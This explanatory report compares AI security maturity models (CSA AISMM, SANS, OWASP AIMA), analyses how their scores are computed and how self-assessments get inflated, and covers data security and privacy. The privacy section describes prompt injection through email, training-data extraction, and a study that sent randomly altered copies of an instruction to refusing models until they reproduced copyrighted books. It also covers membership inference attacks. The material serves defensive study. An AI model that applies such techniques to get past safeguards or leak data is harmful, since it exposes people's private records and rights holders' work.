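# The five dimensions of AI information security: data, models, infrastructure, governance and people

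## What AI security maturity models are and where the five dimensions come from

An AI security maturity model is a scheme for grading how well an organisation protects the artificial intelligence (AI) systems it builds or uses. It divides security work into subject areas and describes a series of levels for each, usually from improvised practice at level 1 to measured and continually improved practice at level 5. An organisation compares its practices with these descriptions to find its current level and see what the next one requires. Security managers use the results to plan their work and to answer questions from boards, customers and regulators.

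Most of these models are new. *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026), by the security vendor Cycode, lists five independent ones that appeared between August 2025 and June 2026. Their categories differ in name and number, but most of their content fits five dimensions, or groups of security practice: data security and privacy, model security and integrity, infrastructure security, governance and compliance, and human factors.

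### Information security and the parts of an AI system

Information security is the protection of information, and the systems that hold it, against three kinds of harm. A loss of confidentiality occurs when someone reads information they have no right to see. A loss of integrity occurs when someone alters data or software without permission. A loss of availability occurs when legitimate users can't get to a system or record when they need it. A control is any technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit such harm. Examples include encryption and a rule that two people must approve a payment.

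Institutions define "security" differently. The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, a German research institute, puts integrity and availability under security in its *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but puts leaks to unauthorised people under data protection. The rest of this report uses the broader and more usual sense of security, which includes confidentiality.

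An AI system has all the parts of an ordinary computer system and several more. For example, a company's customer-service assistant may run on a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce text of its own. The training data may contain personal records that the company must keep confidential. An attacker who can add to the data can change what the model learns, which is known as poisoning. This may leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. Training produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies the file of weights can run the model.

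Serving software loads the weights onto computers called inference servers, passes users' questions to the model and returns the answers. Like any software, it can crash or contain flaws that let an intruder in. The assistant probably also has a retrieval store, a collection of documents from which the system fetches relevant passages to give the model along with the question. If the system doesn't check access rights when it fetches passages, a junior clerk's question can return one from the salary file.

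The prompt consists of the question, the retrieved passages and the operator's standing instructions. All of it reaches the model as text, and models do not reliably distinguish an instruction from material that merely contains one. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in the model's input, perhaps in a web page or a customer's email, and the model follows it as an instruction against the wishes of its operator or user. Outputs also need protection, because an answer can disclose confidential data, and someone who sends enough queries can use the answers to copy the model's behaviour or parameters, which is called model extraction.

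Many assistants are now agents, AI systems that take actions through tools such as email, code or databases. An agent needs its own accounts or credentials, which security teams call non-human identities. What those accounts can access largely determines how much damage a successful prompt injection does. An injected sentence will lead a text-only assistant to give a customer a bad answer, but it can lead an assistant with write access to the order database and a company mailbox to issue refunds or send out other customers' records.

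### The Capability Maturity Model and its descendants

Grading an organisation on such a ladder is much older than language models and comes from software purchasing. In the 1980s the United States government wanted a way to assess its software contractors. The Software Engineering Institute, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the Department of Defense sponsors, began work on one in November 1986. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) traced the method's inspiration to Philip Crosby's 1979 book on quality management, which set out five stages in the adoption of quality practices. Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM, working under Watts Humphrey, had adapted these stages to software, and Humphrey brought their version to the institute.

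The institute released a brief description and a questionnaire in September 1987. Users too often mistook the questionnaire for the model itself, and six years later Paulk and colleagues were still insisting that the questions were only a starting point. The fuller Capability Maturity Model for Software (CMM) grew out of four years' experience with the early version.

Most AI security maturity models still follow the pattern of its five levels. At the Initial level, an organisation's success depends on individual effort and may not last if the people responsible leave. At the Repeatable level, the organisation has enough basic project management to repeat earlier successes. At the Defined level, it has one documented standard process, which each project tailors to its needs. At the Managed level, it measures the process and keeps the results within set limits. At the Optimizing level, it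 uses those measurements to improve the process and prevent known kinds of defect from recurring.

The same levels apply to a security task such as reviewing new AI tools. At level 1, a company reviews a tool only if someone happens to think of it. At level 2, a team that has reviewed one tool reuses its checklist for the next. At level 3, the whole company follows one procedure. At level 4, it measures how many tools bypassed the procedure and how long each review took, and at level 5, it uses those measurements to change the procedure.

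Paulk and colleagues defined maturity as the extent to which a process is "explicitly defined, managed, measured, controlled, and effective". An assessor can tell from documents whether a company has defined and measured a process, but needs results to tell whether it is effective. The CMM distinguished "capability", the range of results a process should produce, from "performance", the results it did produce. In security, the matching distinction is between practices, such as testing models before release, and outcomes, such as breaches, losses or recovery times. Maturity models grade practices, so only outcome data can show whether organisations with higher grades have fewer incidents.

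The CMM's creators acknowledged its limits. They wrote its detailed practices with large government contracts in mind and told other users to apply judgement. They called levels 4 and 5 relatively unknown territory for the software industry because few organisations had reached them, and described these levels partly by analogy with other industries. They also left hiring, developing and retaining competent people largely outside the model's scope, although they considered this a significant issue at every level. A separate People Capability Maturity Model followed in 1995. AI security models still tend to treat staff as a separate subject.

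The method spread from software to other kinds of work. *CMU's Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework* (Carnegie Mellon University) lists the institute's later models, including CMM Integration (CMMI), a resilience model and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. Application security has two models of its own, the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM) and the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM). *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) classes SAMM as prescriptive, meaning it sets out what a security programme should do, and BSIMM as descriptive, meaning it records the activities that assessors observe in real programmes.

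Many general AI maturity models came next, but they did not share a vocabulary. Sadiq et al. (2021), in *Artificial intelligence maturity model*, reviewed 15 studies and found various names for a model's components: dimensions, constructs, elements, indicators and process areas. Seven of the 15 models had some empirical validation, but none of the studies had applied an existing model. By 2026, the Software Engineering Institute, working with the consultancy Accenture, had reviewed more than 100 AI maturity efforts and released a new model with eight dimensions. These general models mostly grade how well an organisation uses AI, and security is only one part of them.

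### Three models of AI security

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security guidance, released its *AI Security Maturity Model* (AISMM) on 19 May 2026. The model grades a company's security programme, meaning the people, rules and tools the company keeps in place to protect all of its AI use. It has five levels, which follow the CMM pattern, and twelve categories in three domains.

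The Foundational domain covers governance, organisation management, identity and access management, and security monitoring. Organisation management here means using technical controls to enforce decisions across the company, for example cloud settings that block unapproved AI services. The Structural domain follows the layers of a deployed system, with one category each for infrastructure, models, applications and data. The Procedural domain covers longer-running work: assessing risks and AI providers, software development and supply chains, privacy and compliance, and incident response.

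Much of this structure comes from the alliance's earlier Cloud Security Maturity Model. The additions include model security, which has no direct counterpart in the cloud version, and a label on each control objective showing which kinds of deployment it applies to. A control objective is the alliance's term for a state that indicates a given level. A company may host a model on its own machines, use one through a cloud provider's managed service, or buy access directly from the model's developer or inside another product. The difference matters because a company that only buys access never holds the weights and has no inference servers to secure.

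The alliance states that the AISMM does not establish whether a particular AI project is secure; it has a separate catalogue of controls and a questionnaire for that. The model assumes that the company already has a general security programme that covers ordinary measures such as managing laptops and staff accounts. It also deliberately excludes how well the security team uses AI in its own work. Mogull (2026) reported in *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* that the overall structure had drawn more than 600 comments in public review, but that the control objectives within the categories had not yet gone through public review.

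Eight days before the AISMM was published, the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, released a model with a different structure. *SANS AI Security Maturity Model™ eBook* (Cochran, 2026) divides AI security into three pillars. Protect covers defending AI systems against attack, Utilize covers using AI to detect and respond to threats, and Govern covers policy and oversight. The model has five stages, from "Unaware/Ad Hoc" to "Optimizing/Adaptive". In its release statement, the SANS Institute (2026) said it created the model because security leaders had read the international standards and understood the risks but still did not know what to do first.

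SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026) turns the model into fifteen questions, five for each pillar. The Protect questions cover the inventory of AI systems, the origin of models and plugins, agent identities, adversarial testing, and secure development. The Utilize questions cover threat detection, alert triage, the search for hidden intruders, the security team's AI skills, and its ability to check vendors' claims about their AI features. The Govern questions cover acceptable-use policy, accountability, risk management, incident response, and workforce training.

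A third of the questionnaire covers the use of AI for security work, which the AISMM excludes by design. A bank that is expert at using AI to sort security alerts earns credit for it from SANS but not from the Cloud Security Alliance, so a stage in one model is not equivalent to the same-numbered level in the other. None of the fifteen SANS questions is about privacy, and none deals with the servers and networks on which AI systems run. Data protection appears in details of other questions, such as whether the inventory records how sensitive each system's data is. Cochran also limits the scope of security, assigning prompt injection, data theft and model theft to the security team, and harmful bias and false answers to legal and risk staff.

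The oldest of the three, the AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA), has no such boundary. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer community that also maintains SAMM, released it in August 2025. Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment* explains that OWASP adapted it from SAMM and gave it eight domains: responsible AI, governance, data management, privacy, design, implementation, verification and operations. Each domain has three levels and, according to Cyber Compliance Watch, two streams, one for putting practices in place and one for measuring and refining them.

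AIMA covers fairness and transparency as well as threat modelling, which makes it the broadest of the three in subject. It has no separate domain for infrastructure or people. Education falls under governance, and server protection has to fit under design, implementation or operations. AIMA descends from SAMM, and its last four domains follow the phases of a software project, so a development team can recognise its own work in them. Anyone assessing how well a company protects its model weights would have to combine findings from several domains.

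In June 2026, OWASP added a second model, which covers only agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes a grid that plots the kind of agent in use, from unapproved tools to custom-built systems, against the strength of the organisation's governance. The magazine lists six kinds of adoption and four levels of governance, while Cycode counts nine kinds and five levels. The magazine says the adoption axis includes multi-agent systems but leaves them off its list, which may explain part of the difference. The grid matches oversight to particular agents and doesn't list security subjects, so it is of little use for comparing categories.

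All three of the broad models grade organisations, so a company at a high level can still release a badly protected assistant. Other schemes grade the product itself. For example, AgentStripes, from Naik and colleagues, rates a single released version of an agent.

### The five dimensions

None of these models uses the five dimensions under the names given above. The five condense the published categories and have no single originator. Two academic papers contain similar lists. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) groups AI security into four modules: governance, data management, model management and platform operation. Adding human factors would make the list almost the same. Sawang and Sornlertlamvanich (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Maturity in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises*, found that general AI maturity models converge on strategy, data, technology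 and infrastructure, people, and governance. They studied the successful use of AI, not its protection, but the overlap suggests that data, technology, people and governance are natural divisions of an organisation's AI work.

Other divisions are possible. ISACA's *CMMI Institute Launches New AI Maturity AIM Model* describes the CMM's direct descendant for AI, which has eight domains, including separate ones for data, people, safety, security and suppliers. Five dimensions are few enough to remember, and each covers something different. The table defines them and shows where the categories of the three security models fit.

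| Dimension | Definition | AISMM | SANS | OWASP AIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data security and privacy | It protects the data that AI systems learn from, look up, receive and produce, and the privacy of the people in that data. | Data Security; the privacy part of Privacy, Compliance and Audit | No question of its own; details within the inventory and secure development questions | Data Management; Privacy |
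| Model security and integrity | It protects the model from theft, tampering and manipulation, both as a stored file and while it runs. | Model Security; prompts and guardrails from Application Security | Model provenance; adversarial testing; secure development | No domain of its own |
| Infrastructure security | It protects the machines, networks, serving software, software accounts and tool connections through which AI systems run and act. | Infrastructure Security and Resilience; Organization Management; tool restrictions from Application Security | Agent identity and authorization | No domain of its own |
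| Governance and compliance | It settles who may decide what about AI, and shows whether the organisation keeps to its own rules and to the law. | Governance; Risk and Provider Assessment; the rest of Privacy, Compliance and Audit | Inventory and ownership; acceptable use; accountability; risk management; validation of vendors' AI | Governance |
| Human factors | It concerns what staff, developers and overseers know and do, including their mistakes and workarounds. | Training, from Governance; human approval, from Application Security | Workforce training; the security team's AI skills | Education, from Governance |
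| Several dimensions at once | | Identity and Access Management; Security Monitoring; AI-Supported Development and Supply Chain; Incident Response | Incident response and auditability | Design; Implementation; Verification; Operations |
| Outside the five | | | AI for threat detection, alert triage and threat hunting | Responsible AI |

The models fit the five dimensions unevenly because each sorts by a different principle. The AISMM mostly follows the functions of a security department, SANS sorts by purpose, and half of AIMA's domains are phases of a project. The five dimensions sort by what is being protected or whose conduct is at issue. As a result, five of the fifteen questions in the SANS column fall under governance, and none is mainly about data. AIMA has two whole domains for data but none for models or infrastructure.

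Of the five dimensions, people fits the three models least well. All three put staff training under governance, which is reasonable because management decides whether training happens and pays for it. But a category score can then hide the difference between a company with good policies and a company whose employees follow them. An organisation may have an AI committee, a written policy and a register of approved tools, and still have staff who paste contracts into an unapproved chatbot because the approved one is slow. Tools used for work without the organisation's approval or knowledge are usually called shadow AI. Treating people as a separate dimension makes this gap visible. It also covers the human reviewer who approves an agent's actions. The AISMM lists this safeguard under application security, but its value depends on whether the reviewer is paying attention.

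Identity, monitoring and incident response are also hard to place, because they serve every dimension. A login system controls who can read the training data, who can replace the model file and which tools an agent can use. Monitoring may look for unusual model queries or file transfers. The Cloud Security Alliance gives each of the three its own category, which suits a security department that has a team for each. Sorting by asset splits each team's work across several dimensions, which is a drawback of condensing the categories into five dimensions.

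When a control could fit more than one dimension, it belongs to the one whose asset or actor it acts on. Permissions on a retrieval store act on data, so they belong to the data dimension. A short-lived credential for an agent acts on a software account, so it belongs to infrastructure. Logging a model's answers to detect manipulation is a model control, while logging network connections is an infrastructure control. Incident response also spans several dimensions. The plan for who may shut a system down belongs to governance, restoring a clean copy of the weights belongs to models, and staff drills belong to people.

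Suppose a customer's email contains a hidden instruction, and the company's agent obeys it and sends a price list to a stranger. A filter that catches the instruction before the model acts on it is a model control. Access rights that keep the agent from reading the price list protect data, and a block on mail to unknown addresses is part of infrastructure. Approving the agent's access to the mailbox is a governance decision. An employee who notices the strange message in the sent folder and knows whom to call falls under human factors.

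## How a maturity score is worked out

A company may have only some of the controls that would stop its agent from sending out the price list. To give the company a maturity level, someone has to compare each practice with a written description and decide how to combine the results. SANS combines them into one overall stage, while the Cloud Security Alliance keeps a separate level for each category.

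### The SANS calculation

The SANS questionnaire takes about ten minutes. For each of the fifteen questions, the respondent picks a score from 0 to 5 by matching the organisation to short descriptions. On agent identity, for example, an organisation scores 0 or 1 if its agents share credentials or reuse those of people and other software. It scores 2 if some agents have their own credentials, and 3 if every agent has its own identity, limited access and a documented human owner. For a 4, the organisation must also replace credentials automatically and have a formal process for closing old agent accounts. For a 5, it must grant permissions only when an agent needs them.

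Respondents who can describe a practice but can't point to a document, policy or metric for it should give themselves no more than 2. Cochran describes this limit as automatic, but respondents to the online questionnaire apply it themselves. The limit also favours companies that document their practices. A small company whose engineers give every agent its own credentials, but have never written the practice down, gets a 2, while a larger one with a documented procedure that staff often skip can more easily claim a 3. Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues heard a similar worry from a start-up while designing the maturity model in *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024). The start-up had working AI ethics processes but no company-wide policies, and feared that an assessor would see only the missing policies.

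Each of the three pillars then has a score between 0 and 5, and SANS takes a weighted average. In the default profile, Protect and Govern count for 35% each and Utilize for 30%. Govern's weight rises to 40% for government and defence and to 45% for education and research.

Two caps keep strength in one pillar from hiding a severe weakness in another. The overall stage can be at most one above the Govern stage (the governance cap) and at most one above the stage of the lowest pillar (the lowest-pillar cap).

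A company that scores 5 on Protect, 5 on Utilize and 1 on Govern, with illustrative weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, has a raw score of 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Because Govern is at 1, the caps bring the company down to stage 2. The published weights give raw scores of 3.6 in the default profile, 3.4 in government and defence and 3.2 in education and research, but the company still ends at stage 2 in all of them.

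The governance cap turns out to be redundant if all the scores are on a single scale. The lowest pillar can't be higher than Govern, so one above the lowest pillar can't be higher than one above Govern:

min(Protect, Utilize, Govern) + 1 ≤ Govern + 1

The governance cap never changes the result, because the lowest-pillar cap is equally strict when Govern is the weakest pillar and stricter when another pillar is weaker. With Protect at 1 and the other pillars at 4, for example, the governance cap would allow stage 5, but the lowest-pillar cap allows only stage 2. SANS presumably states the governance rule separately for emphasis.

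The weights also have a limited effect on the final score. A weighted average can't be lower than the lowest pillar's score, and the cap keeps the final score from being more than one point above that. Changing the industry profile can therefore move the final score by at most one point. A company with pillar scores of 5, 5 and 1 gets the same overall stage as one with scores of 2, 2 and 2, although the two need to do very different work next.

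The caps apply to pillars, not to single questions. If a pillar's score is the mean of its five answers, a company with four 4s and a 1 for agent identity scores 3.4 on Protect. But Cochran requires a documented human owner for every agent from stage 3, and data classification (sorting data by sensitivity) before a company can leave stage 1. The cap rules include neither requirement, so an assessor has to check both separately.

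Cochran recommends a target of stage 2 for organisations that use only basic AI features in bought software, and stage 3 or above for most that process regulated data or run AI for customers. Stage 5 is for organisations that want AI security to set them apart from competitors.

### Indicators and targets in the AISMM

The Cloud Security Alliance wrote no indicators for level 1 of its model, because an organisation at that level has no AI-specific capabilities to measure. Each of the twelve categories has one to three indicators at every level from 2 to 5. An organisation that meets an indicator is probably at or near that indicator's level. The indicators are a sample, chosen because they separate one level from the next, and an organisation may replace one with its own if the substitute represents the same level. Substitutions make the model easier to fit to a particular company but make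 comparisons between companies less reliable.

The alliance gives "manual reconciliation across three sources" as one example of a level 2 indicator. Suppose the sources are a company's register of approved AI tools, its purchasing records and its network logs. Once a quarter, an analyst compares them by hand and looks for tools missing from the register. The company can repeat this exercise, as level 2 requires, but it doesn't yet have one reliable record of its AI tools.

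An assessor would want evidence beyond the analyst's word. The alliance's companion document lists evidence for each indicator, such as logs, configurations, registry entries and decision documents. Here, the assessor might look at dated copies of the last few comparisons, the entries the analyst added to the register, and the company's decision about each unapproved tool. If the only evidence is a procedure and an empty spreadsheet, the company hasn't met the indicator.

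The Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue of controls, the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), has more detailed instructions of this kind. Under the alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers*, an auditor checking the control on independent assessment first examines the written policy. The auditor then confirms that the people who manage the AI systems don't control the assessment, that an assessment takes place at least once a year, and that records show it covered outside services as well as the company's own practices.

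An organisation sets a target for each AISMM category, with a date, such as level 4 in security monitoring within twelve months. The alliance advises organisations not to aim for level 5 in every category, and says most shouldn't aim for it in most categories. Moving from level 4 to level 5 is often difficult and expensive, and for many uses it reduces risk too little to justify the cost. The alliance considers level 3 or 4 reasonable for many large companies across the foundational and structural categories, with level 4 or 5 in the few that matter most to them. Smaller companies and those new to AI may start by aiming for level 2 or 3.

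A company can choose to be at level 4 in monitoring and level 2 in model security, perhaps because it only buys access to other companies' models. An average score of 3 would hide that choice.

### Why averaging levels is unsafe

Averaging is also a problem mathematically because it treats the steps between maturity levels as equal. The levels form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distance between them. Nobody has established that the step from level 3 to level 4 is as large as the step from level 1 to level 2. The alliance calls its levels "qualitative, not quantitative".

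Suppose company A is at levels 3 and 4 in two categories, and company B is at levels 1 and 5. A has the higher average. If the five levels are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead of 1 to 5, their order stays the same, but B has the higher average.

| | Levels | Average | Recoded levels | Recoded average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 3 and 4 | 3.5 | 4 and 8 | 6 |
| Company B | 1 and 5 | 3 | 1 and 16 | 8.5 |

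Doubling and equal spacing are both arbitrary, but if the last step really is the largest, the doubled numbers may be more accurate. Without an independent measure of what each level is worth, such as losses avoided, neither average shows which company is more mature.

In the maturity model published by Dotan and colleagues, evaluators consider each statement in a questionnaire and rate the organisation's practices low, medium or high on three criteria: how much of the subject they cover, how robust they are, and how varied their contributors are. A low rating earns 1 point, medium 2 and high 3, so each statement receives between 3 and 9 points. The model converts these points to a score from 1 to 5: 3 points become a 1, 4 or 5 points a 2, 6 or 7 points a 3, 8 points a 4, and 9 points a 5. It then averages the scores.

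Converting points to scores can reverse the ranking of two organisations. If one has 7 points on each of two statements and another has 4 on one and 9 on the other, the first has the higher average, 7 against 6.5. After conversion, the first scores 3 and 3 while the second scores 2 and 5, so the second has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. Dotan and colleagues expected that organisations might not know how to interpret an aggregate score.

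Some comparisons hold however the levels are numbered, as long as the numbers keep the levels in order. If A is at least as high as B in every category and higher in at least one, A is ahead. The number of categories that have reached their targets also stays the same. Comparing lowest levels works too if level 2 in one category is comparable to level 2 in another, which the model's designers have to judge. The SANS caps are based on the lowest pillar, so they limit most of the distortion that the SANS weighted average could cause.

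### Self-assessment compared with outside assessment

Even a sound calculation depends on honest and competent answers. Dotan and colleagues expected evaluators to interpret the same evidence very differently. They also warned that an organisation could learn to score well while its AI systems still did harm. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. The best evidence on how far self-assessed scores can be trusted comes from governments that have collected them for years, though it concerns general cybersecurity rather than AI security.

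United States defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 requirements in the NIST SP 800-171 standard and report a score for how fully they meet them. According to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the top score of 110 means that a contractor has fully implemented every requirement. The lowest possible score is -203, which is 313 points below the top, so each missing requirement lowers the score by nearly three points on average.

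In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was -142. MORSECORP didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed the company. In a 2025 settlement, it admitted these facts and agreed to pay $4.6 million (Department of Justice, *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *For Better or MORSE* (2025), called it the first settlement of its kind based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessment produced a lower one.

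The MORSECORP case came to light through a whistleblower's lawsuit, so it shows how wrong a reported score can be but not how often scores are wrong. Audits of whole groups of organisations give a better idea of frequency. In the Australian state of New South Wales, auditors checked nine agencies against 20 mandatory requirements and found that every agency had overstated its maturity on at least one. Seven couldn't produce evidence for their ratings on the Essential Eight, a set of basic security measures from the Australian government, according to iTnews' *NSW gov cyber security progress "insufficient", audit finds*. However, a single overstatement among the 20 requirements was enough for an agency to be counted, and missing evidence doesn't prove that a control is missing.

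Australia's federal auditor found that five of 18 government bodies had rated themselves at the required level, "managing", but only one of the five had appropriate evidence, according to iTnews' *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year*. A year later, two of 19 claimed that level and both could support the claim, iTnews' *Cyber basics still beyond fed gov as Essential Eight mandate looms* reported. The first audit may have made agencies more careful, though the numbers are too small to tell. Checking only organisations that claim to have passed also misses any that rated themselves too low.

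The British government relied on self-assessment until 2023. Officials had estimated that a quarter of government organisations met the minimum standards in 2022, based on what the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) calls "limited and subjective data". Under a new scheme, departments assessed 72 critical systems and independent reviewers checked 58 of them. The results showed that many departments had low maturity in basic controls, including monitoring and the inventory of equipment and software. The National Audit Office concluded that resilience was lower than the government had estimated. The new scheme used a different standard, so inflated self-assessments don't explain the whole gap.

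Outside assessment costs money and needs trained assessors. By October 2024, a US government team had assessed 357 defence contractors and other entities. The Department of Defense expected about 8,350 medium and large ones to need certification from outside assessors. It had planned to start requiring these certifications more widely on 10 November 2026, but suspended the plan in July 2026, largely over the cost to small businesses, which SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) put at more than $7 billion. The self-assessment requirements remain in force. A task force has since outlined short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

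Contractors have become less sure of their scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors that Merrill Research ran for the security company CyberSheath in May 2026, when contractors still expected the outside assessments to go ahead. The average self-reported score had risen from 33 to 51 in a year, but the share who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate had fallen from 89% to 65%. The prospect of an outside assessment may have led some to check their answers more closely.

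## Data security and privacy

This dimension covers confidentiality and lawful use of the data that an AI system learns from, retrieves, receives and logs. Security concerns who can reach the data, while privacy concerns what anyone, including an authorised user, may learn from it about a person. For example, a health insurer can encrypt its claims data, restrict access to its database and approve an analyst to use a model trained on the claims. If the analyst uses the model to work out that a neighbour has filed a claim, that is a privacy failure even though the security controls worked.

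Most familiar controls, such as passwords, encryption and permissions, deal only with security. A company can have all of them working properly and still know little about what information its models reveal. The governance dimension covers what the law allows the company to do with personal data.

### One customer record from training to output

Suppose a woman asks her broadband company for a payment plan because she is ill and can't work. The company now holds a record of her name, address, debt and illness, and that record can leak at five points in the company's AI systems.

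A company may fine-tune a model on old support cases, which means continuing to train an existing model on the company's own data. The model may then reveal parts of one customer's case to someone else. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that a fine-tuned model can paraphrase confidential material as well as repeat it word for word. A model trained on files from several departments can draw on any of them, whoever is asking.

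**Retrieval.** Her case may also be in a retrieval store. The software usually turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for passages whose numbers are close to those of the question. If the software ignores permissions, any employee who asks about payment plans may see her case. The embeddings need protection too, because attackers can recover approximate text from them, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in retrieval systems, describes staff who write personal details into documents without realising that the company will later index them for retrieval.

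A chatbot's web page can leak what a user types into it. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined the web pages of 42 chatbot platforms, including some for health and legal questions. Nine sent users' exact prompts to outside tracking companies, and 21 sent the titles of conversations. Many also sent email addresses, which let a tracker connect a conversation with a person.

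Prompts can also leak after a user sends them. From July to November 2026, the security researcher HD Moore and his team sent AI services about two million prompts, each with its own fake secret, such as a password or the key to an empty cloud account. Each secret went to only one provider, so any later attempt to use it showed which provider had leaked it. According to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the test revealed that intruders had broken into three providers undetected and that resellers were logging prompts.

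Most services keep conversations after they end. In October 2026 it emerged that 302.ai, a company that offers many AI models through one service, had left a cloud storage area open to the internet. The news site Cybernews discovered the problem. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported that the storage area contained 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the files also included business documents. Nobody has confirmed malicious access, but someone may still have copied the files. The chats could be read without attacking a model. Ordinary storage permissions would have prevented the exposure, and deleting old chats would have made it smaller.

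An AI assistant's answer can reveal confidential data to someone who isn't allowed to see it. For example, an employee authorized to see one customer's case might ask an assistant to draft a reply to a different customer, and the assistant might use the first customer's case as an example. Bhatt and colleagues describe a deliberate attack of this kind, in which Bob hides instructions in an email to Alice. Her assistant follows them and hides confidential text in its draft reply. The attack can succeed even if people review both the email and the draft. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that a system should check the permissions of everyone who will receive an answer, not only those of the person who asked.

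### Extracting memorised text

Training adjusts a language model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For some passages in the training data, the weights store enough information to reproduce the text almost exactly. Researchers call this memorisation. They use the term extraction for recovering the memorised text from the model.

Early attackers had a model generate a lot of text and then picked out the passages most likely to be training data. According to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), later studies found that memorisation increases with model size, the number of times a passage appears in the training data, and the amount of context the attacker supplies. One team extracted gigabytes of training text from various models, some of it by telling ChatGPT to repeat a single word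 forever.

Commercial models now have safeguards against reproducing text from their training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested these safeguards in *Extracting books from production language models* by trying to extract 13 books from four models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening and asked it to continue word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team sent many copies of the instruction with random changes to spelling, capitals and word order until one worked. Once a model complied, they repeatedly asked it for more without supplying any more of the book.

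Researchers recovered 95.8% of the text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude, 76.8% from Gemini and 70.3% from Grok. Claude took 258 versions of the instruction. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 and refused to continue after the first chapter, so they recovered only 4.0% from it. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

Most of the experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book, and the settings differed between models, so the percentages can't be used to rank the four companies. Famous novels are also easy to extract because many copies and quotations of them circulate online, while the broadband customer's record might appear in a training set only once. The experiments are good evidence that safeguards on commercial models can fail, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could extract her record.

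Leak tests can also give false alarms. Capable models will repeat text from the prompt whether or not they trained on it, so *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends comparing training text with similar text that the model can't have seen. A company testing its fine-tuned model could run the same prompts with invented customer records. If the model completes the invented records as accurately as the real ones, it is guessing or copying from the prompt.

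### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A record's presence alone can reveal sensitive information. If a broadband company trains a model only on customers in debt, anyone who can show that a customer's record was in the training set learns that the customer is in debt, even if the model never repeats any of it.

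Membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a record was in a model's training data, work because a model usually predicts text it has trained on a little better than text it hasn't. Some text is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it, so strong attacks need a comparison. The attacker trains reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model more closely resembles on that record. A common measure of success is the AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random outside record. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect attack has an AUC of 1.

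The largest test of a strong attack is by Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights on ordinary web text. When models saw each example once and trained on the amount of text considered optimal for their size, the attack's highest AUC was 0.699, against a model with 85 million weights. Against the largest model, it scored only 0.553. The attack scored 0.753 against a model with 140 million weights that also saw each example once but trained on much less text than the optimal amount.

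Commercial models are far larger than any of these, so the figures don't transfer directly, but there is reason to expect the attack to stay weak. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that bigger models train on more data in fewer passes, so each example has less effect on the model.

Training on the same data repeatedly makes the attack stronger. Hayes and colleagues trained one small model once on a full dataset and another of the same size twice on half of it. The attack's AUC was 0.620 on the first model and 0.744 on the second. It reached 0.797 on a somewhat larger model trained for ten passes over the data.

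Of the 1,000 examples that the attack rated most likely to be training data, 713 were, but none was practical to extract. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A company that tests only for extraction could therefore miss a membership leak.

Fine-tuning is the more worrying case for most companies, because the datasets are smaller and more sensitive. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports attacks on versions of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on Asclepius, a set of synthetic clinical notes. On the model with 70 billion weights, the best attack identified 12.2% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Even an attack that misses most records can expose a few people with high confidence. If half the candidates were in the training data, a record flagged by this attack would have a 92% chance of being one of them (12.2 ÷ 13.2).

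### Retrieval that checks permissions

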